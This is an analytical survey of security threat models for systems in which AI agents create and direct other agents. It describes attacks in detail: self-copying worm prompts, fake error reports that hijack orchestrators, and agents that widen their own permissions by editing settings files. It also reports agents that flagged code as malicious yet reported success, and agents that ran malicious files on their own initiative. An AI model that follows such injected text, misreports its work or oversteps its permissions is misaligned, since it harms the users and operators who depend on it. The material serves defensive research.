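# Threat models for systems in which AI agents create and configure other agents

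## What an agent factory is and where it can be attacked

An agent factory is a system in which AI agents create, configure or govern other agents. Such systems spread in 2025 and 2026, as makers of AI products let one agent divide a job and start other agents to do the parts. They raise a distinct security problem, because anyone who can influence the agent that configures the others can influence every agent it sets up. Research on this problem draws on two older subjects, the protection of information in shared computers, studied since the 1970s, and prompt injection, named in 2022. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in which a model treats text it was given to work on as a command.

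### The parts of an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text it has received so far. An agent is an LLM that ordinary software, called the framework, runs in a loop. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes the loop as perception, reasoning and action. The framework gathers input, such as a user's message or the contents of a file, and joins it to the agent's instructions and whatever it retrieves from memory. The model takes this text and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

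The instructions, or system prompt, set out the agent's role and rules. Memory includes the running conversation, any database the agent searches, and files kept between sessions. Tools are programs the agent can start, such as a browser, a mail client, or a command line. A skill is an installable package of instructions and tools that extends an agent. Permissions determine what the tools may access, and an operating system or a server enforces them regardless of what text the model receives.

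An agent's instructions do not enforce permissions, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a system prompt may tell an agent to show each user only the records that user is allowed to see. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, expect such an agent to reveal more once someone persuades it to, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They would put the check in the database query instead.

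An agent's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour before it starts work: its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to log in to other systems), model, and lifetime.

### How agents configure agents

A small company, for example, wants a weekly comparison of its suppliers' prices. An agent called the Planner receives the request and creates three other agents. The Researcher reads the suppliers' web pages, the Mailer sends the comparison to the company's buyers, and the Deployer, which holds the credentials for the company's web server, publishes the comparison there. The Planner is the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It is also the parent, and the other three are its children. The children exchange nothing directly, so any text that passes between them goes through the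 Planner.

Here the parent creates its children while the task runs. Kimi Agent Swarm, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot, does this on a much larger scale. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps with its K2.5 model, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps with K2.6. Zhang (2026) cites these figures in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, but treats them as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced.

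Agents can also create a whole team of agents before any of them starts work. MAS-Zero, a research system in Zhang's survey, automates the design of multi-agent systems without supervision. Commercial software offers a simpler version; Cai and colleagues note that major frameworks can write prompts for custom sub-agents from a user's description. If such a generator had produced the company's four agents, an attacker would need to tamper with it only once to put a flaw in every weekly run.

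Finally, an agent can edit persistent files that other agents load. Many frameworks load an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, each time an agent starts and treat it as trusted guidance. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, keeps configuration and notes in workspace files that its agents write in one session and load in a later one. An agent may load a file that it wrote itself, but if several agents load the same file, a single edit configures all of them and remains after the agent that made it stops running.

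### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an application retrieves web pages or emails, strangers can insert text into its prompt without accessing the application directly. In this attack, which they named indirect prompt injection, someone places hostile instructions in content that an agent reads. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built on GPT-4, where the planted text could control whether and how the application called other programs. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

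Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give a definition that makes the rate precise. The text a model receives is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory, the responses of sub-agents. Developers intend the model to follow s and u and to treat d purely as material. In an indirect injection the attacker places a text x inside some part of d. Write T(C, x) for the altered context and R for the model's response, which varies from run to run. The attacker wants the x that maximises

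Pr [ R achieves the attacker's objective ], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x)).

An attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reached its stated goal, estimates this probability for the texts that the testers tried. The maximum over all possible texts is at least as high, so a better attacker could succeed more often even if the measured rate is low.

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives instructions and data as one sequence, from which it predicts the next token. For example, a recruiter's system may instruct the model to score a CV, and the CV may contain hidden text asking for approval. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the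 database separately, so that the engine never executes the data. LLMs have no such separation, and he concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

Vendors label the text with tags that show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tagged an entire conversation about gardening as the user's. The probes still rated the passages that had been the model's own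 reasoning at 85 per cent for reasoning and only 2 per cent for user text, so the manner of the writing had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70 per cent where they measured the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim, offering a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it leaves open how rare successful attacks can become. Success rates have already fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that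 2.0 per cent succeeded within fifteen attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. An operator who runs one agent on a few pages a day may reasonably accept those odds, but the risk is greater when an agent reads thousands of strangers' pages and then decides what other agents may do.

Creating an agent can also raise the authority of untrusted text, a problem specific to factories. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents on how much authority each source of text should carry. An operator's prompt ranks high, a user's message ranks in the middle, and web pages, tool outputs and messages from sub-agents carry no authority. This ranking is not a standard, but the vendors broadly agree on what belongs at the bottom. Suppose the Researcher's report contains a sentence that a stranger wrote. The sentence reaches the Planner with no authority. If the Planner copies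 it into the Deployer's instructions, the Deployer receives it as part of its operator's prompt, which ranks near the top, and nothing in the Deployer's context shows where the sentence came from.

### What an attacker gains from each part of a configuration

An attacker who controls an agent's instructions can direct the powers the agent already has. He could make the Mailer copy every message to his own address, but he could not make it log in to the web server. Control of memory works more slowly, because a planted entry does nothing until the agent retrieves it, perhaps weeks later. Greshake and colleagues described injections that copy themselves into memory to survive the end of a session. Cai and colleagues add that hostile instructions can pass from a parent's memory to its children.

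An agent's tools determine what it can do. The Researcher reads web pages, but with a command line it can also run code. A tool also returns text to the model, so whoever controls the tool controls part of the prompt.

Credentials are more useful to an attacker than any of these in one respect, because they work without the agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's in-house team of attackers found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials and were open to anyone on the internal network. The team could often collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. Switching off an agent does not revoke credentials that an attacker has already taken.

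A child agent's resistance to prompt injection depends a good deal on which model it runs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates within fifteen attempts on the same benchmark: 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. By these figures, an attacker who can switch a child from Opus 5 to Luna becomes more than twenty times as likely to succeed, without changing the child's instructions. The ranking of the models depends on the test, however. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own trials of indirect injection, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Luna (2.94 per cent) than against Sol (3.77 per cent). The number of attempts matters too. In the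 benchmark that Schneier quotes, a single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed about 38 per cent of the time, well above the measured 20 per cent, which suggests that a model that resists an attack once tends to resist it again.

An agent's lifetime determines how long a successful attack on it lasts. Cai and colleagues distinguish agents that keep a session going, and so accumulate any malicious content they take in, from agents that do one task and then shut down. Shutting down clears that content, but an attacker who controls the short-lived agent's starting prompt corrupts every new copy.

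An attacker who controls an agent with the right to stop other agents can prevent them from sending messages. For example, if the Researcher could terminate the Mailer and an agent that checks the others' work, the buyers would receive no comparison and nobody would receive a warning. In Cai and colleagues' model, only an agent's parent and the root agent have this right by default.

### The threat model

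A threat model describes the assets a system's owner wants to protect, the adversary and what he can do, the entry points he can use, and the system's trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a place where text or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one and should be checked.

The 1975 classification in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* still works for the assets. It sorts violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. For the company, release would mean a competitor getting the price comparison, modification would mean a stranger changing the web server, and denial would mean the weekly run failing.

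The adversary who needs the fewest resources is an outsider with no company account who can only place text where an agent reads it. For the Researcher, this is anyone who can write on a page it visits. Damianakis and Psounis assume that he knows roughly what sort of application he is attacking but cannot see its system prompt. People already place such text on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000, and a Google measurement showing that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

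A supplier is better placed because he publishes a skill, or a software package the framework depends on, and the company installs it itself. His code then runs with whatever access the agent's software has, so he doesn't need to manipulate a model. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) recounts two cases from a report by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models, was available on the public Python repository for three hours. Users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times, though this count includes repeat downloads and so overstates the number of victims. In the other case, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a connector between agents and external tools, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line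 that sent data out.

The third adversary is an agent that misbehaves with no outsider involved. The Deployer might delete files that stand in the way of its task, or act on an outdated price list that it inherited from the Planner. It is already inside the system and holds valid credentials, so a defence that only filters incoming text will not stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem with people, and their definitions allow an intruder to be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

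The trust boundaries of the company's system are as follows.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who may have written it | What is at risk beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web to Researcher | Pages | Anyone | The accuracy of the report |
| Researcher to Planner | The report | The Researcher, or the author of any page it read | The Planner's decisions about which agents to create and how |
| Planner to Mailer | Recipients and message | The Planner, with passages from the report | Confidential prices |
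| Planner to Deployer | Files and orders | The Planner, with passages from the report | The web server |
| Supplier to all four agents | Skills and packages | The publisher, or whoever has taken over his account | Everything on the agents' machines |

Each of these agents would pass a common rule of thumb, Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent that works without human approval to have at most two of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison named the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". The Researcher reads untrusted pages and contacts outside sites, but it has no private data. The Mailer and the Deployer have private data and can communicate externally, but they read no web pages. Checking each agent separately misses that the system as a whole has all three, because the Planner carries text from one child to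 another.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two ideas that predate language models explain most of what goes wrong along that path. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, of which the most often quoted is least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Under this principle, the Researcher gets a browser but no passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an auditor must examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

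The same paper gives an example that also applies to agent factories. To determine whether a user, O'Hara, could reach file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he may change the rules of access to X, whether he may change who may change those rules, and so on. The same checks apply to whether the Researcher could reach the web server. The Researcher holds no credentials, so it cannot reach the server now. But the Planner can hand out those credentials, and it acts on texts that include the Researcher's report, so the Researcher may be able to gain access through the Planner. The Planner is also the hardest of the four agents to restrict, because an agent that may grant a power can in effect use it. Its privileges therefore amount to the sum of its children's.

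The second idea comes from an incident at a commercial time-sharing service. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident, which happened about eleven years before the paper. The service's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates their code, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for his debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

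No component had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The customer would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, which he did not have.

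The Mailer is in the same position as the compiler. Its right to send email comes from the company, but the address may come from a web page, through the Researcher and the Planner. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, because a programmer can write a compiler that keeps its two authorities separate, but nobody knows how to make a model do so reliably. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the Planner from creating the Deployer once it had read the Researcher's report, which is safe but defeats the purpose of the system.

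Least privilege alone would not have prevented the damage at Hardy's company either. A licence limited to the statistics file would have protected the bills, but Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too, and a customer could still have named that file. The Deployer has the same problem. Even if its credentials cover only the one server and folder its job requires, it can still publish there whatever a stranger's web page has led the Planner to send.

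## 2024 to 2025: injected instructions pass from agent to agent

An injected instruction that stays in one agent can misuse only that agent's powers. It can do more harm in an agent factory if the agent's output carries it to other agents. Researchers demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024 with prompts that copy themselves.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such a prompt and named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the application searches a store of documents, here the user's past emails, and adds the closest matches to the model's context. The prompt has three parts: text meant to give it priority over the assistant's instructions, an order to repeat the whole prompt in the output, and the harmful task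 itself, called the payload.

The attacker sends an email containing a malicious prompt, and the victim's assistant stores it. When the victim later asks the assistant to write a message on a related subject, it retrieves the attacker's email as context. The assistant then copies the prompt into the new message, along with confidential details from the other emails it retrieved, and the recipient's assistant stores that message too. The attack depends on an application that stores, retrieves and processes incoming mail automatically, but nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link.

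Cohen and colleagues first tested the Morris II worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that also reads images. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. It adds that the work established feasibility but did not observe a worm spreading through public email. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of worms that persist in agents' files, objects that Morris II ran on simplified assistants and stops spreading once the assistants' search no longer brings up the infected message.

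Morris II travels between assistants that belong to different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) applies the idea inside a single application, where several agents work for the same user and only one of them reads outside text. Like the Morris II prompt, its prompt carries a payload and an instruction to copy itself, but the payload gives each agent a different task according to its tools. The prompt also includes a data field, which collects information from each agent it passes through. Normally a chain of N agents performs N different jobs, written as f₁ ∘ f₂ ∘ … ∘ f_N(x). After infection every agent runs the same function, and the chain becomes PromptInfection^(N)(x, data).

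In their experiment, the first agent in the chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it planned, summarised, edited and wrote. They paired 120 user instructions with three threats (scams, manipulated content and links to malware) to make 360 cases. They also tested data theft, in which the attack must compromise the reader, then an agent with access to a file of personal records, then an agent that writes code. As a control, they used a prompt that did not copy itself and only told the first agent to pass an order to the second.

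When all the agents could see the full message history, the self-copying prompt's success rate was 13.92 per cent higher than the control's on GPT-4o and 209 per cent higher on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In data theft with more than three agents, however, the control did better by 8.48 per cent on average, probably because copying the prompt gives each agent one more thing to get wrong. Self-copying became necessary when agents saw only part of the history, as they do in many real systems. The self-copying prompt's success rate fell by about 20 per cent, because one uninfected agent stops the prompt from spreading, but the control hardly ever got past the second agent. In the example company, the Deployer is the third agent on the path, after the Researcher and the Planner, so the control would rarely reach it.

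Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-3.5 withstood infection more often than GPT-4o, but they still consider GPT-4o more resistant because it ignored 66 per cent of self-copying attacks, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-3.5. These percentages come from a chart of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of the failed attacks rather than of all attacks. On that reading, GPT-3.5 mostly escaped infection by accident, because it garbled the prompt, did nothing or produced an error. GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes, which also made it better at carrying out the attacker's task.

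They also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, after replacing one agent's instructions. With 10 agents, the infection reached all of them by turn 4.7 on average, and with 50 agents by about turn 11. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and an importance score from 1 to 10 that an LLM assigned. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average score of 1.94, and at that score the infection died out after three turns. When the text included an instruction aimed at the scoring model, which operators would not normally count as one of their agents, the text's score rose to 10 and the infection spread.

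Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. Alone it reduced the success rate by only 5 per cent, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely more on a text's style than on its label. Another technique, marking, inserts a special symbol to separate agents' text from users'. It stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted their prompt to it, and then 76 per cent of attacks succeeded. Tagging and marking together stopped every attack they tried. But they wrote their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated prompts might succeed more often, and marking's failure against an adapted prompt is a reason to doubt any reported success rate of zero.

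### How a child's report redirects the orchestrator

An attacker doesn't need a self-copying prompt if the orchestrator will act on his instruction without one. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how this happens. If the Deployer in the example company could also run programs, the attack would go as follows.

1. The Planner asks the Researcher to read a supplier's price list.
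2. The page contains text that looks like an error report. It claims that the list cannot be read in the ordinary way, and names a remedy that involves running a program the attacker supplies.
3. The Researcher, which cannot run programs, reports the error and the remedy to the Planner.
4. The Planner takes this as news about the progress of the task and looks for an agent that can apply the remedy.
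5. The Deployer receives an order from its parent and runs the program.

The Researcher followed its instructions when it read the page and reported what it found. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, the status reports, error messages and progress updates that the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. Their attack targets the metadata. They describe it as a case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the child, which the orchestrator trusts, passes on the stranger's request as its own report.

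They define the attack formally. The system is a directed graph whose vertices are agents and whose edges are the connections between them. A run is an action trace, a sequence in which the output of each action determines which agent acts next. The attacker supplies an input d′ such that the trace is normal up to the moment when some agent processes d′, and from then on consists of actions the attacker chose:

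A₁ → … → Aₙ(d′) → attack trace.

The redirection lasts until the run ends. Orchestrators are especially exposed because they are supposed to look for another way when a step fails. A system that ignored error reports would resist this attack but would be much less useful.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models). They varied the wording of the false error and of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. A malicious web page led the systems to run the attacker's code in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Simple averages of the per-model figures in the same table are mostly higher, at 48.5 to 76.5 per cent, so the reported range may understate the effect. When the page showed the false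 error only as a screenshot, the attack still succeeded in 27 to 36 per cent of runs under AutoGen.

The researchers also tried three injection templates from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs, so the same systems looked almost immune or badly vulnerable depending on which injections the testers used. By the usual definition, hijacking the orchestrator is an indirect prompt injection aimed at the coordination between agents instead of at one agent's instructions, although the researchers conclude that it is a new and separate kind of attack.

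The contrast with direct requests is just as sharp. When the user himself asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never ran it. With the web page, systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of runs. (The Gemini models never refused the direct request, so for them the contrast means little.)

Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the system either. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused, but the agent that reads files then wrote a different malicious program, with a comment advising against running it, and a third agent ran it. In another run, which involved no deception, the user asked about a harmless file, and the system went on to explore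 the folder, found one of the experimenters' malicious files and ran it. These are anecdotes, and the paper does not give their frequency, but they show why an operator cannot rely on individual agents' refusals as evidence that the whole system is safe.

Results also varied with the framework. Attacks using a malicious file on the user's own computer succeeded in 58 to 77 per cent of runs under AutoGen and Crew AI but in only 3 per cent under MetaGPT. Data theft, which takes more steps, usually worked better on Crew AI with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, too, the more capable model carried out the attack more reliably.

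### Refusing a user and obeying a peer

In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the disguise changes along with the route, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would treat the same order differently if another agent delivered it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 models in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They used three ways to deliver an order to install malware that would give the attacker control of the computer. In the first, a user typed the order to an agent with command-line access. In the second, an agent found it in a poisoned document while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent retrieved it from a poisoned document and passed it to a second agent, which had command-line access.

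Of the 18 models, 17 carried out the order when a user typed it, 15 when it was in the poisoned document, and all 18 when it came from the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models which resist an order from a user or a document will carry out the same order from another agent. Later papers often cite the study for this conclusion.

The percentages count models, not attempts. Of the 18 models, 17 obeyed the instruction when the user typed it, 15 when it was in a document and 18 when it came from a peer agent. Only one model refused the user and then obeyed a peer, and only three refused the document and then obeyed a peer, so the finding about refusals rests on four models at most. It is still worrying that all 18 obeyed a peer, but the study is better evidence that models of mid-2025 were weak in general than that they were especially vulnerable to other agents.

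A plausible reason for this weakness is that the second agent in this set-up never hears from the user and gets all of its work from the first. If it distrusted those messages, it would have nothing to do. The company's Deployer depends on the Planner in the same way. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the problem to training, because safety mechanisms were designed for conversations between a human and a model. They may be right, but even a better-trained Deployer would not know where an order originated.

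### Data theft past a working access control

Many of the early demonstrations left out safeguards that a competent company would have. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) include one of these, database access control, in *OMNI-LEAK*. Their orchestrator has two child agents, one that turns questions into database queries and one that sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. If a user lacks the right privileges, the database agent has no access to the private table during that user's session, so the user cannot reach it through that agent, whatever they type.

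The attacker therefore plants his text in the public table, perhaps as a junior employee who may add entries, or through a customer complaint that the company files automatically. He then waits for a privileged user to ask a question that touches the entry. The database agent reads the planted text and retrieves the private numbers, which it may now do because the user has privileges. It reports the numbers to the orchestrator along with an instruction to send them to the attacker's address, and the orchestrator passes the job to the notification agent. Rittenhouse and Johnson's sound advice to put the check in the database query doesn't stop this attack, because the query passes the check.

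Naik and colleagues tested five models with 10 attacks. Each attack had two versions, one for an attacker who knows how the database is laid out and one for an attacker who doesn't. With five innocent questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, there were 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right data reached the right address. They calculated the expected number of questions before a leak by dividing the number of runs by the number of successful runs and rounding up. The ranges below cover the three database sizes.

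| Model in all three agents | Questions per leak, attacker knows the layout | Questions per leak, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leak in the others | no leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | no leak |

Hiding the layout helped somewhat, and the size of the database made no consistent difference. Naik and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a rate of one in 500, because a company of 100 people could leak its data within five days. That assumes each person asks one question a day and every question touches the planted entry. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of at least one leak in five days is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Most questions in a large database would not touch the entry, so the real wait would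 be longer, but the attacker needs to succeed only once and loses nothing by waiting.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record ended when Naik and colleagues kept it as the orchestrator but ran the children on GPT-4.1 mini. Data then leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker child had paraphrased the planted instruction in its report, so the orchestrator saw nothing suspicious. With GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Sonnet 4 in the children, leaks were rare or absent. An operator who saves money by using the best model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as children therefore has the worse of the two arrangements, at least against this attack, because the agent that reads the hostile text most needs to recognise it.

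Sonnet 4 also leaked data in a variant without the notification agent, where the planted text instead asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. On its own, Sonnet 4 never did this, but with an orchestrator above it (also Sonnet 4), it did so once in 78 to 500 questions. Naik and colleagues guess that Sonnet 4 had been trained to be wary of suspicious email addresses, which this variant doesn't contain. Adding an orchestrator also made GPT-4.1 several times more likely to leak, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely. So testing an agent alone can understate or overstate how likely it is to leak in a team.

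### What holds for the models of 2026

Newer papers do not always test newer models. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They wrote 50 hostile texts for each attack and revised those that failed. Injection through tool outputs, including poisoned documents, succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts, injection between agents in 31 per cent, manipulation of the orchestrator's routing and merging of results in 28 per cent, and direct injection by a user in 19 per cent.

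For each attack, Paul and Nandy report the highest rate observed among three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so the 31 per cent for injection between agents is not a measure of the current risk. That figure also seems to assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent. If so, an outsider would first have to compromise an agent through a tool's output, and the chance of completing both steps would be nearer 0.43 × 0.31, or 13 per cent, assuming the steps are independent. The ranking of the channels is more useful than the rates, because it suggests that text from outside was still the easiest way in.

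Paul and Nandy report that signing every message between agents, with a record of its origin, cut injection between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. The Researcher's signature on a report proves only that the Researcher sent it, and some of the text may have come from elsewhere, so the benefit must come mainly from the record of origins or from blocking attacks that forged messages. They claim that all four of their defences together reduce the attack success rate to 4.2 per cent, but the figures in their table average about 3.2 per cent across the 14 attacks.

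A smaller study found less contagion. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave a secret to one agent in a group conversation running on Llama 3 8B and tried to make it spread. The agent revealed the secret in one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it. This is weak evidence because they ran each test only three to five times, on a small model from 2024. Still, it suggests that instructions spread when an attacker designs them to, not simply because agents talk to one another.

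Qiao and colleagues also looked at how an orchestrator chooses its agents. They had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro pick an agent for each of 106 flight bookings from short descriptions, with a duplicate of the proper booking agent among the options. When the two descriptions differed only in tone, the models chose the more positive one about 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who can write an agent's description may not need to inject anything, because a more positive description can be enough to get the agent chosen.

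*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using mid-2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator has four children, one of which is secretly given a harmful or careless goal while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so the damage happens only if it gives a child the authority to do so. The experimenters also vary the label the orchestrator sees for each child: its model name, its tier (frontier or cheap), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family.

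With truthful family labels, the orchestrators obtained the risky child's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks. When the labels were reversed, so that relatives and outsiders swapped labels, the share was 74.6 per cent. The effect on actual harm was smaller. The risky answer determined what was done in 18.1 per cent of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed ones. Even this difference may be partly due to another cause, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the labels.

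Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators acted on the risky child's answer in 72.0 per cent of cases even though another child had contradicted it. This is an average over 16 combinations of model and framework, ranging from 48.0 to 100 per cent. It covers only runs in which a contradiction arrived, which were uncommon. When orchestrators could consult as few children as they liked, no evidence against any answer appeared in 73.2 per cent of tasks. In 760 of 27,826 runs, a child kept its authority after being contradicted. Kimi K3 had one of the highest rates of acting on contradicted advice, 92.0 per cent, but the lowest score for harm at the end of a task. The 72 per cent therefore measures bad judgement in a particular situation, not the rate of successful attacks.

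Requiring answers from all four child agents gave limited protection when one of them recommended something dangerous. A safer answer was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0 per cent. The risk spread further in 13.4 per cent of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5 per cent when it did so afterwards.

For current models, separate experiments cover two parts of the path from a web page to a powerful agent. The tests of Claude Opus 5 and its rivals in the previous section measured how often hostile text takes control of the agent that reads it, and the best models now resist well. Mao and colleagues start from a child that already has a bad goal and measure what its orchestrator does next. They tested no models from Anthropic or Google. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of tests, but its two rates should not be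 multiplied because the attacks and conditions differ. The old success rates of 45 per cent and more probably overstate the danger to a system in which a strong current model does all the reading. An operator who gives the reading to cheaper models cannot assume the same, and nothing in Mao and colleagues' results suggests that a newer orchestrator will catch what a compromised child reports.

They also tested three remedies, all with the Minimax-M3 model. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. Forcing a check before any change to the user's files helped in two frameworks. In OpenClaw, where few of the children's answers reached the orchestrator, it made most measurements worse. Certifying the labels, so that the orchestrator knew they were genuine, increased the harm in all three frameworks, though in OpenClaw only from 16.7 to 16.9 on their scale. A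 certificate can show which model a child runs, but the orchestrator also needs to know what the child has read and who gave it its goal.

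## 2025: agents rewrite their own settings and each other's

The attacks of 2024 and early 2025 delivered an instruction to an agent that already had the privileges the attacker wanted. In the summer of 2025, security researchers showed that an instruction can also make an agent give itself new privileges, if it can write to the file that sets its permissions. Researchers first found this kind of attack, called privilege escalation through configuration, in coding agents, which routinely write files and often keep their own settings in files.

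### Why permission to write can be permission to run

A coding agent reads and edits source code in a project folder, or workspace, on a developer's computer, and it can also run commands. Because a command can do far more damage than an edit, most products ask the developer to approve each command that isn't on a trusted list. Products often keep this list in a settings file. If the agent can write to that file without approval, it can add any command to the list and then run it. Permission to write files therefore unintentionally gives the agent permission to run programs.

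Editing the list of tool servers has the same effect. Tool servers are separate programs that give an agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The settings contain the command that starts each server, so whoever edits the list can choose a program for the computer to run. Editing an instruction file such as AGENTS.md has a weaker effect because the file cannot grant the agent new permissions.

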